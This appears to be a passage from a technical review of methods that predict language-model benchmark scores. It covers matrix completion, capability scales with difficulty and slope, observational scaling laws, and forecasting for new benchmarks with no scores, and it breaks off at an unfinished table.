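The dated test is closer to real forecasting. It covers 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 scores. The method had data from only 23 earlier models when predicting DeepSeek-R1's scores, and from 59 when predicting GPT-5.1's.

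Counting revealed scores as zero error distorts the results most for models with few scores. It matters much less for the three models with more than 60:

| Model | Scores | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Judging by these three, ten scores typically reduce the error to about 4 or 5 points rather than 2.57. Most of the improvement comes from the first five, which is still useful for deciding which evaluations to run.

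The test also gives BenchPress information that a forecaster at the time might not have had. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe it, the cutoff applies to the release dates of models, not the dates of scores, so an old model's result on a benchmark created later could stay in the training data. They also dropped any hidden score for which BenchPress could not produce a prediction. That would include scores on a benchmark for which no earlier model had a score, which is the case that matters for a new benchmark.

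#### Predicting a benchmark with few scores

Only the last test in the table hides most of a benchmark's column. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of visible scores from five to ten, which lowered the median error to 4.96 points and narrowed the typical 80% range from 32 points to 25. With twenty visible scores, the range was still 23 points wide.

This is encouraging for a benchmark that has been out for a few months, but the visible scores were a random sample, unlike the early scores of a new benchmark.

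### Which benchmarks are hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seven factors that might explain why BenchPress predicts some benchmarks worse than others. Three clearly affected both the error in points and the error as a percentage of the true score.

Benchmarks with a wide spread of scores were harder to predict, partly because the same error in standard deviations amounts to more points on those tests. An error of 0.3 standard deviations is 3 points if the standard deviation is 10, but 7.5 points if it is 25. A low error in points can therefore be misleading. If every current model scores between 0% and 3% on a new test, BenchPress can predict those scores to within a point or two, but this doesn't help predict when scores will start to rise.

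Benchmarks with few observed scores were also harder to predict. To check that this was not just because obscure benchmarks are unusual, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three-quarters of each benchmark's training scores and predicted the same hidden cells again, and the errors increased.

The third reason was the lack of a strongly correlated neighbour, meaning another benchmark on which models score in nearly the same pattern. Of the 132 benchmarks that shared enough models with another to check, 127 had a neighbour with a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative. The median correlation with the closest neighbour was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, between a suite of safety tests and a coding benchmark.

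Those correlations are less impressive than they look. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated them for any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both, all of them frontier models. If scores on two unrelated tests are normally distributed, the correlation across five models will be above 0.85 or below −0.85 about 7% of the time. A new benchmark with five early scores, compared with 132 unrelated ones, would therefore correlate that strongly with about nine of them by chance, so a forecaster can't tell from five scores which old benchmarks a new one resembles.

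Sharing a topic label with other tests made no significant difference to how predictable a test's scores were. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that compare a new maths test only with older maths tests. Harder and easier tests were also about equally predictable when error was measured in percentage points. Hard tests had larger relative errors because their scores are low. Predicting 2% for a true score of 1% is off by one point, but the relative error is 100%.

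BenchPress was more accurate for reasoning models, models with high scores and models with a close peer in the table. A new frontier model is usually a reasoning model with high scores, but it may not have a close peer if it is much stronger than all earlier models.

#### Judging single predictions

These findings can help identify which predictions to trust. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate each prediction's error. Its inputs included the number of scores for the model and the benchmark, their strongest correlations, and how much predictions for the cell varied across methods. The median actual error was 1.83 points among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated errors, and 3.10 points among the lowest 60%.

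Each BenchPress prediction also has a range, based on past errors, that should contain the true score 90% of the time. The typical range was 27 points wide. So any single score can still be very uncertain, even when the median error is below 5 points and half of the model's results are visible.

### Other ways to complete the matrix

BenchPress predicts a single number and calculates its range separately, whereas probabilistic matrix factorisation treats the factors themselves as uncertain. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the scores of 108 models that handle both images and text, across 176 datasets. It assumes that each score is normally distributed around the product of the model's and the dataset's factors, and that the factors are normally distributed around zero. A sampling method then draws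 hundreds of plausible sets of factors, each of which gives a different estimate for a missing score. If these estimates vary widely, the score is uncertain, and a developer can run that evaluation first. Choosing evaluations this way reduced prediction error faster than choosing them at random.

The method beat simple baselines when more than 10% of the matrix was visible. Below that, its basic version did worse than predicting the average. The assumption that factors lie near zero strongly affects its predictions when there are few scores to outweigh it. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding side information, such as a model's size or a short description of a dataset, so that similar datasets start with similar factors. They ran the evaluations themselves and hid some of the results from the method. This avoids the selective reporting in public score tables but makes their test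 easier than real use.

A simpler version of probabilistic factorisation did poorly in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, with a median error of 8.16 points in logits. It lacked the model and benchmark offsets, but that probably doesn't fully explain the poor result, because Soft-Impute also lacks offsets and had an error of 5.10. Soft-Impute fills in the missing scores with rough values, finds the closest rank-2 table, replaces the filled-in scores with values from that table, and repeats.

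*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* describes MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters, trained on more than a million artificial matrices and no real ones. Its layers alternately combine information along rows and along columns. It gives a probability distribution for every missing cell, without further fitting and without assuming a fixed number of factors.

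In the test on benchmark scores, its developers selected up to 15 benchmarks to reveal for each held-out model and predicted the model's other scores. They compared MatrixFormer with a regression based on correlations between benchmarks. The errors below are RMSE in standard deviations, with 15 benchmarks selected:

| Score matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress data, February 2026 | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
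| Nine collections merged | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Text-embedding models | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables but not on the two fuller ones. The first row uses an early version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data but not their prediction method, so it doesn't show whether MatrixFormer is more accurate than BenchPress. An RMSE of 0.907 is also not very precise, since it equals about 18 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points. That figure isn't comparable with BenchPress's 4.6, because 4.6 is a median and some of the held-out models had none of the selected scores.

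More information about the models can help when scores are scarce. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* compares models by the text of their stored answers, even when they answered different questions. On 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, adding this method to low-rank completion reduced the mean absolute error from 9.6 points to 6.9. On 18 tasks from HELM with all 93 models, it reduced the error only from 10.5 to 10.0. The method requires access to the stored answers, and some models must already have scores on the benchmark being predicted.

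None of these methods is designed mainly for models stronger than any in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with the method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which summarises each model with a few capability measures and fits a separate curve for each benchmark. On the sparse public matrix, the best version of that method had an error of 5.94 points, worse than BenchPress. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider that method better suited to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone, because it describes how scores change as capability grows.

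## Capability scales that give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope

A second family of methods describes how benchmark scores rise as models get stronger, which matrix completion does not. It gives each model one or more capability numbers and each benchmark an S-shaped curve that converts capability into a score. A forecaster who knows a benchmark's curve and has an estimate of a model's capability can then estimate the model's score, even if it is stronger than any model in the table of existing results.

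The approach comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The theory normally uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues use overall benchmark scores instead, because question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

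C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ is the inverse of the logit. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope, α, reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the curve is steep. If they range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of 2.77/α.

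Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI illustrates this with ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes differ.

| Benchmark | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 | ECI points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | about 13 |

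A model with an ECI of 145 gets almost the same score on both curves, so a forecaster who saw only that score couldn't tell which curve the benchmark follows. For a model five ECI points stronger, the two scores differ by 13 percentage points.

In logits, the formula is a straight line, α·C − α·D, so it is a one-factor model with capability as the factor and the slope as the loading.

### Fitting the curves and fixing the scale

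C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them from 1,324 benchmark scores. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then use least squares to adjust all of them together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Each of the 179 models has a capability, and each of the 38 benchmarks has a difficulty and a slope, which makes 255 values. Fixing the scale removes two, leaving about five scores for each value to be estimated.

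The fit can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models link them. For example, models released between an old model and a new one may have scores on both the old model's benchmarks and the new model's. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because such models add little to these links.

The ECI originally used least squares too, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full expression to minimise:

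Σ (predicted score − actual score)² + (0.1/P)·(sum of the squares of all C's, D's and α's)

P is the number of free parameters, which would be 253 for the data Ho and colleagues used. The second part is a small ridge penalty, like the one in BenchPress.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D doesn't change the predictions, because every difference C − D stays the same. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope α doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

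Epoch AI linearly rescales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI says an ECI value means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. When a model has been run on the same benchmark with different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest score.

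Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It treats scores as noisiest around 50% and less noisy near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI sets the values of the two anchor models, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's range is relative to them. The fit also estimates how much slopes vary across benchmarks, and uses this to pull the slope of a benchmark with few scores towards typical values. This helps with new benchmarks as long as they behave like older ones.

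Many new tests don't qualify for such scales. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a similar curve to build a price index for AI services. It includes only benchmarks that have at least ten scores each from models released before and after July 1, 2024, and whose scores still vary enough among the later models. The first rule ensures that each benchmark links older and newer models, but it would exclude a new test that people have run only on current models.

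### How well the curves fit

The curves explain an average of 71% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 9 points.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities and the curves from the same scores they used to measure the fit, so the fit doesn't show how well the curves forecast new scores. The averages also leave out benchmarks with 25 or fewer scores, and a new benchmark starts with that few.

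A ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time, gave a mean squared error of 0.0098, or an RMSE of about 10 points. The R² of 0.86 pools all benchmarks, so it partly reflects knowing which are easy and which are hard. Most benchmarks would also have kept most of their scores in each fit.

A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit just as well as the S-curve, with a mean squared error of 0.0095. The two shapes differ most near the ends. The straight line stays at exactly zero for models below its starting point and then rises at a constant rate, while the S-curve rises slowly at first. A forecaster therefore can't use the overall fit to choose a shape for a test on which the best model scores 3%, although the choice could matter a lot there.

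Ho and colleagues have better evidence that capability predicts results on tests outside the table. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before the model's success rate falls below a given level. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures and keeping the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used GPQA Diamond scores instead of capability and a median of 0.62 across 18 single benchmarks. Time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks, so this is close to predicting scores on a new benchmark, except that more than a dozen models already had results.

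#### Where one capability number misses

On SWE-bench Verified, a software test, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower than the curve predicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

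No choice of capability numbers can fix both errors. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's capability would improve the prediction for SWE-bench Verified, but it would also raise the prediction for every other benchmark. When all slopes are positive, if the formula predicts that one model will outscore another on one benchmark, it predicts the same on every benchmark.

Estimating a model's capability from a single domain can change the forecast considerably. Epoch AI's domain-specific indices keep the benchmark curves fixed and re-estimate each model's capability from maths or software benchmarks alone. In its example, a model has a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160. For a hypothetical new maths test with a difficulty of 155, the general ECI gives a predicted score of 50%. The maths ECI gives 60% if the slope is 0.08, as on WeirdML, and 74% if it is 0.21, as on ARC-AGI. For cybersecurity, Epoch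 AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index included almost none, so a forecaster who used the general ECI for a new hacking test would be relying mostly on results from other fields.

### Observational scaling laws

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues instead measured capability on a fixed set of standard tests and then fitted a separate curve for each harder target.

The first step is a principal component analysis of the standard tests, which gives each model three numbers. The second step fits a curve to the target's error rate, which is 1 minus the score:

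error = h·σ(w₁·PC-1 + w₂·PC-2 + w₃·PC-3 + c)

The w's set how much each component matters for this target, and c sets the target's difficulty. The number h lies between 0.8 and 1, which allows for very weak models getting up to 20% right. In most of the experiments, the best value of h was 1, which makes no such allowance.

The name comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Within a model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), though families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore use the components in place of compute and include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute isn't public.

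Their most relevant test for new benchmarks used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They summarised each model by its results on seven simpler tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, maths and programming. They then fitted the curve to the weaker models on each agent benchmark and held out the top tenth, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10% above those used for fitting. Programming ability had a large weight on both benchmarks.

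This is encouraging, but there were only three predictions, and the weaker models' agent scores were already available. A broader test used four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump once models reached a certain size. For two of the tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For the other two, which tested arithmetic, they used a lower cutoff because many of the smaller models already scored close to 100%. The components predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did.

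They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves fit the newer models well, which is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody could have adjusted the curves to match the results.

For a new benchmark, someone would first have to collect scores from models across a range of capability. In a study of prompting techniques on a maths test, Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. A benchmark's creators could therefore run a dozen older models as well as the latest ones, but this wouldn't help much if all the older models score zero.

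### Several skills per model family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict scores for models that nobody has trained yet. Their method starts from a model's size s (its number of parameters) and the amount of text t used to train it. For skill k of a model in family i, the formula is

skill = a(i, k) + b₁(k)·log s + b₂(k)·log t + b₃(k)·log s·log t

The a's measure how efficiently a family turns size and data into each skill. The b's are the same for all families. An S-curve then converts a weighted sum of the skills into a benchmark score, and its lowest value is the score expected from guessing.

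Because families share the slopes b, one small model can be enough to place a new family. If the smallest model reasons better than expected from its size and training data, the method assumes that the family's larger models will have the same advantage. If each family also had its own slopes, placing a new family would require at least two of its models.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They revealed only the smallest model's scores in a family and predicted those of the larger models. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with a separate skill for each benchmark. The method also often beat simpler ones based on compute. So a few shared skills were enough to predict these scores, with fewer numbers to estimate.

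The version with three skills separated reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Training models to follow instructions greatly raised their instruction-following skill but had mixed or slightly negative effects on the other two. But the labels are subjective, and instruction following was no longer a separate skill when Maia Polo and colleagues used two or four skills.

Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted the coding scores of Llama 3 70B without including that model in the fit. They predicted its skills from its size and training data, then converted those skills into a score using a curve fitted to other models' results on the same coding test. But the method needs both inputs, which developers often keep secret for their best models, and it usually needs at least one existing model from the same family. Its most accurate version also learns the shape of the curve from data,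 and they warn that this may not work for models very different from those in the fit.

### Fixed curves compared with matrix completion

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with observational scaling laws in an appendix. The older method needs every model to have scores on the same standard tests, which almost never happens in their matrix. To get around this, they tried using the eight benchmarks with the most scores and filling in only the gaps there, and also tried filling in the whole matrix first.

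| Method | Median absolute error | Median error relative to the true score |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 points | 7.77% |
| Observational scaling laws, eight benchmarks | 5.94 points | 9.85% |
| Observational scaling laws, whole matrix filled in | 12.17 points | 21.87% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the data. Ruan and colleagues used benchmarks with less than 5% of the scores missing, and each benchmark they trained on had scores for at least ten models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix is mostly empty, so the regression for a single benchmark often has fewer models than parameters to estimate. The eight-benchmark version also can't use a model's other scores directly, whereas BenchPress uses all of them.

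The comparison hides scores throughout the table, so it mostly measures how well each method fills gaps among known models. It doesn't test how well they predict the scores of much stronger models from weaker ones, a task that suits observational scaling laws better, and it doesn't include Sloth or Ho and colleagues' method. So it is good evidence for using BenchPress to complete a sparse table, but it doesn't establish which approach is better for forecasting.

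#### What a fixed curve gains when there are few scores

BenchPress describes each benchmark by a mean, a standard deviation and two loadings, while Ho and colleagues need only a difficulty and a slope. Their capability scale also accounts for which models were tested. If only five similar frontier models have scores on a benchmark, those scores will differ little, and BenchPress will tend to treat capability as making little difference on it. A capability scale compares the spread in scores with the spread in those models' capabilities, so it can still find a steep slope.

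Suppose a model at 150 on the ECI scale scores 12% on a new test, and we want to predict the score of a model at 160. The prediction is 23% if the new test has WeirdML's slope and 53% if it has ARC-AGI's. One score therefore leaves a wide range of predictions, even if we assume that the new test's slope lies between those two.

Suppose a second model, at 140, scores 4%. Exactly one curve passes through both points, with a slope of 0.12 and a difficulty of about 167, and it predicts 31% for the model at 160. If the second model had scored 2% instead, a difference of two questions in a hundred, the prediction would be 48%, or 17 points higher. Assuming a curve reduces the amount of data needed, but with only two scores, a little noise in either can change the forecast substantially.

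Scores near the middle of a benchmark's range are much more informative than scores near the ends. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that uses the ECI formula, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would place a model at an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The second margin is larger because the curve is nearly flat at 95%. It is probably too large, since the calculation assumes equal noise at every score, and real scores vary less near the ends. Under Epoch AI's current noise assumption, it would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

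### Guessing floors and faulty questions

The basic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but scores on many tests span a narrower range. A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25%, and a model can't normally reach 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

These two problems bias forecasts in opposite directions. The table below shows two invented tests, both with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 once the floor or ceiling is included. Each model is ten ECI points stronger than the one before. The predictions come from an ordinary 0–100% curve through the first two scores.

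| Test | First model | Second model | Third model, predicted | Third model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, so a floor of 25% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 62.5% |
| 43% faulty questions, so a ceiling of 57% | 28.5% | 50% | 72% | 56% |

On the first test, the weak models' scores come mostly from guessing, so the ordinary curve looks too shallow and the forecast is too low. On the second, the first two scores give no sign that progress is about to stop.

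Capability scales can correct for guessing in several ways. The basic version of Sloth starts most multiple-choice curves at the score expected from chance. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this for each question, with a floor of 1/k when there are k options. Epoch AI instead rescales scores so that the score expected from chance becomes zero, which turns 40% on a four-option test into 20%. These corrections assume that a weak model does no worse than chance, but Epoch AI notes that a model can score below chance because it gives its answers in the wrong format.

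Epoch AI also rescales scores when it knows a benchmark's error rate. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for the harder Tier 4, so a score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 40/57, or about 70%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update released on June 12, 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A forecaster can work out a test's guessing floor on the day it comes out by counting the answer options, but may not learn its true ceiling until much later.

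## What can be said about a benchmark with no scores at all

Matrix completion and capability scales both use scores on a benchmark to estimate its properties. When a benchmark has no scores, which is called a cold start, neither method can predict them from scores on other benchmarks. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because those scores don't contain the missing information.

### Why other benchmarks' scores can't fill an empty column

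The argument has four steps:

1. If a score matrix has rank 2, a model's score on the new benchmark is u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b), where the u's describe the model and the v's describe the benchmark.
2. Scores on other benchmarks can reveal the u's. Suppose they reveal them perfectly.
3. The new benchmark's v's appear only in the formulas for its own scores, and nobody has observed any of those.
4. A forecaster can therefore choose any v's at all. The completed matrix will still have rank 2 and still match every observed score.

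The existing scores give no reason to prefer one set of v's for the new benchmark to another. In a rank-1 example, suppose three invented models have u's of 1, 2 and 3. Their scores on a new test could be 5, 10 and 15, or 30, 60 and 90, or all zero, and each possibility fits the old results equally well. Results from another hundred old benchmarks would make the estimates of the u's more precise, but they wouldn't help choose between these possibilities.

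If the score matrix has rank 2, a new benchmark's column has two unknowns instead of one per model, so two exact scores from models with different profiles would determine all the others. Similarly, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *Certifiable Evaluation* that if scores have rank r, a model's results on fewer than r tasks guarantee nothing useful about its results on unseen tasks. They estimate an effective rank of 8 for their matrix of 157 models and 86 tasks. If the true rank is closer to 8 than to 2, a new benchmark would need about eight scores.

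Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress cannot calculate a mean or standard deviation for a benchmark with no scores. The benchmark's v₁ and v₂ then appear only in the ridge penalty, λ(v₁² + v₂²), which is smallest when both are zero, so the rank-2 correction disappears. The prediction depends only on the model's average on other benchmarks. From this we could predict, for example, that a model will score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the new benchmark, but not what the average or standard deviation will be.

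Results on other benchmarks are enough to put the models in a rough order on a new one. Nearly all benchmarks in the matrix correlate positively with general capability, so a much stronger model will probably score higher than a weaker one on the new test. But the order doesn't determine the scores themselves, which might be 3% and 1%, or 95% and 80%.

On a capability scale, a benchmark's expected scores depend on its difficulty and slope. With no scores, every pair of values fits equally well, even if we know each model's capability exactly. Fitting software may still produce a prediction, but the prediction comes from the software's default assumptions. In the original least-squares version of the ECI, for example, the penalty would set the difficulty and slope to zero, and a slope of zero gives a predicted score of 50% for every model. Epoch AI's newer Bayesian fit would more sensibly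 use values typical of other benchmarks.

### What the first two scores add

One score gives one equation with two unknowns, the benchmark's difficulty and its slope. If a model at 160 on the ECI scale scores 10%, the difficulty is about 170 with ARC-AGI's slope and about 187 with WeirdML's. That difference of about 17 points is nearly as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

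A score of zero is even less informative. A model that fails all 100 questions could still have a true success rate of 3%, so a forecaster learns only that the difficulty is above some minimum, and that minimum depends on the slope.

A second score gives a second equation. The slope is the difference between the two logits divided by the difference in capability, so the estimate is much better when the models are far apart:

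| Capabilities | Scores | Estimated slope | Range if each score is off by up to one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 160 | 5% and 12% | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 158 and 160 | 10% and 12% | 0.10 | 0 to 0.21 |

With the second pair, we can't tell whether scores rise with capability as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI or don't rise at all. Benchmark creators usually test strong models, which tend to be this close together in capability. Forecasters would learn more about the slope from one weaker model that scores clearly above zero than from another frontier model.

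BenchPress must determine four numbers for each benchmark instead of two, so even without noise it would need scores from four suitably different models.

Before the first score arrives, information about difficulty and slope has to come from outside the matrix.

### Predicting from descriptions and questions

Forecasting scores on a benchmark with no results is harder than high accuracy figures in earlier work can suggest. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, covering 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. A small neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in results hidden at random, but the figure fell to 86% when the researchers hid all results for certain model families on certain tasks.

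But the network's training data still included other model families' results on those tasks. Ye and colleagues never tested a task without any results. Their network represented each task by a separate on/off input, so it would have learned nothing about a task missing from its training data.

#### Text descriptions

To predict scores on a benchmark that has none, a method needs inputs that describe the benchmark. Park and colleagues used only text when they tested GPT-5. They collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had a language model write an anonymous description of each test from the papers about it. The descriptions included details such as the topic, answer format and scoring rule, but no results.

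This is a cold start, since GPT-5 was given no scores from any benchmark. Its mean absolute error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 for always predicting the average, and it did about as well on results from 2025. On the 549 results from 2025 that came from the paper introducing the dataset, its error was 15.1 points, slightly higher than the 14.7 on established datasets.

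Park and colleagues also predicted 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for the average. So memory of published results probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5's accuracy.

Predicting each score from the tests with the most similarly worded descriptions was much less accurate. Its error on the 2025 results was 21.2 points, only slightly better than always predicting the average. GPT-5 seems to have used some knowledge of what GPT-4 and GPT-4o could do. Seven PhD students who read a sample of the descriptions had an error of 19.6 points, higher than GPT-5's on the same sample.

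An error of 15 points leaves the difficulty very uncertain. If the prediction is 20% and the true score could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the range is 2.3 logits, or 23 ECI points at a slope of 0.1. A description is therefore less useful than one actual score, because the score would leave only the slope uncertain.

Park and colleagues examined the 100 worst predictions of accuracy and attributed 32 of them to GPT-5 underestimating how errors add up in tasks with several steps. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A forecaster who reads "simple additions" in the description could easily expect a much higher score.

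The study's main limitation for forecasting is that it covers only two models. By the time GPT-5 came out, researchers had published thousands of results for GPT-4. No results exist yet for a model that will appear in two years, so a forecaster would also have to estimate that model's abilities.

#### Text features in matrix factorisation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, combined text with a score matrix of 285 vision-language models and 28 benchmarks. They started from probabilistic matrix factorisation, in which an empty column's factors stay near zero. To avoid this, they used a text encoder to turn documents about each benchmark into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and calculated the benchmark's factors as

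v′ = v + h·Y

The method uses the benchmarks that have scores to learn the table Y, which converts text features into factors. A new benchmark then gets factors similar to those of benchmarks with similar descriptions.

In the second stage, GPT-5.1 reads the documents and the statistical prediction. It compares the model being forecast with others in the same family and with models of similar strength, then proposes an adjustment, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The final prediction is the statistical one plus the adjustment times the confidence.

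Wang and colleagues did hold out whole benchmarks, in three groups. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points:

| Held-out group | Factorisation alone | With text features | With GPT-5.1's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (one benchmark) | 39.9 | 44.6 | 11.3 |
| Reading text in images (three) | 44.6 | 38.4 | 19.4 |
| Chinese (three) | 38.9 | 36.4 | 12.1 |

The errors in the first column are what we would expect from the argument about empty columns. If the factors are near zero, so are the predicted scores, and the error is roughly the benchmark's average score. Text features helped only a little and made the maths predictions worse. This isn't surprising, because the method had to learn the more than 10,000 values in Y from at most 27 benchmarks.

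GPT-5.1 removed most of the error, but it started from predictions that were far too low. Wang and colleagues don't report how well a constant guess would have done on these benchmarks. In their test on newer models, always predicting the overall average gave an error of 13.0 points, compared with an average error of 14.3 for GPT-5.1 in the table above. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different scores, but it provides no evidence that the full method beats a constant guess on a new benchmark.

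GPT-5.1 may also have reproduced some scores from its training data. Wang and colleagues filtered scores out of the documents, but they couldn't remove what the model had already learned, and they apparently gave it the real names. The held-out benchmarks included well-known tests such as MathVista and TextVQA. In the Chinese group, the held-out tests included the Chinese version of MMBench, whose English version stayed in the matrix.

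The paper's headline improvement of 14.46% comes from a different task, predicting new models' scores when one or two of their other scores are known.

#### Ratings of individual questions

A forecaster who has the benchmark's questions can use them as well as a description. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which has a language model rate each question on 18 scales. The scales run from 0 to "5 or above" and cover such things as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work involved. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer correctly. Averaging the predicted chances of a correct answer over all the questions in a new benchmark would give a predicted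 score.

They used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and measured accuracy by AUROC. This is the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared the ratings with two methods that work directly from the text of the questions:

| What they held out | Ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama model |
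|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings carried over to new benchmarks better than the text did. The ADeLe Team write that the method is highly accurate on completely new tasks and benchmarks, but they show results for new questions and new tasks, which are easier cases than new benchmarks.

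Zhou and colleagues don't report errors for whole-benchmark scores, which a forecaster needs. On held-out benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by about 4 points on average. This average could understate the error on a single benchmark, because predictions that were too high on one benchmark and too low on another could partly cancel out.

The ratings also work less well for strong models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Many questions in a new frontier benchmark would probably be at the top of the scale, where ratings can't distinguish questions that next year's models will solve from those that will take much longer. Zhou and colleagues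 suggest adding levels up to 10, but calibrating these would require hard questions.

### Telling a language model the real names

A language model may contain information about a benchmark that no description includes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested GPT-5.5 on the same hidden scores they had used to compare matrix-completion methods. For each hidden score, the prompt included results from the five models whose other scores correlated most closely with the target model's. One version of the prompt named the models and benchmarks, while the other replaced the names with anonymous labels.

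| Method | Median absolute error |
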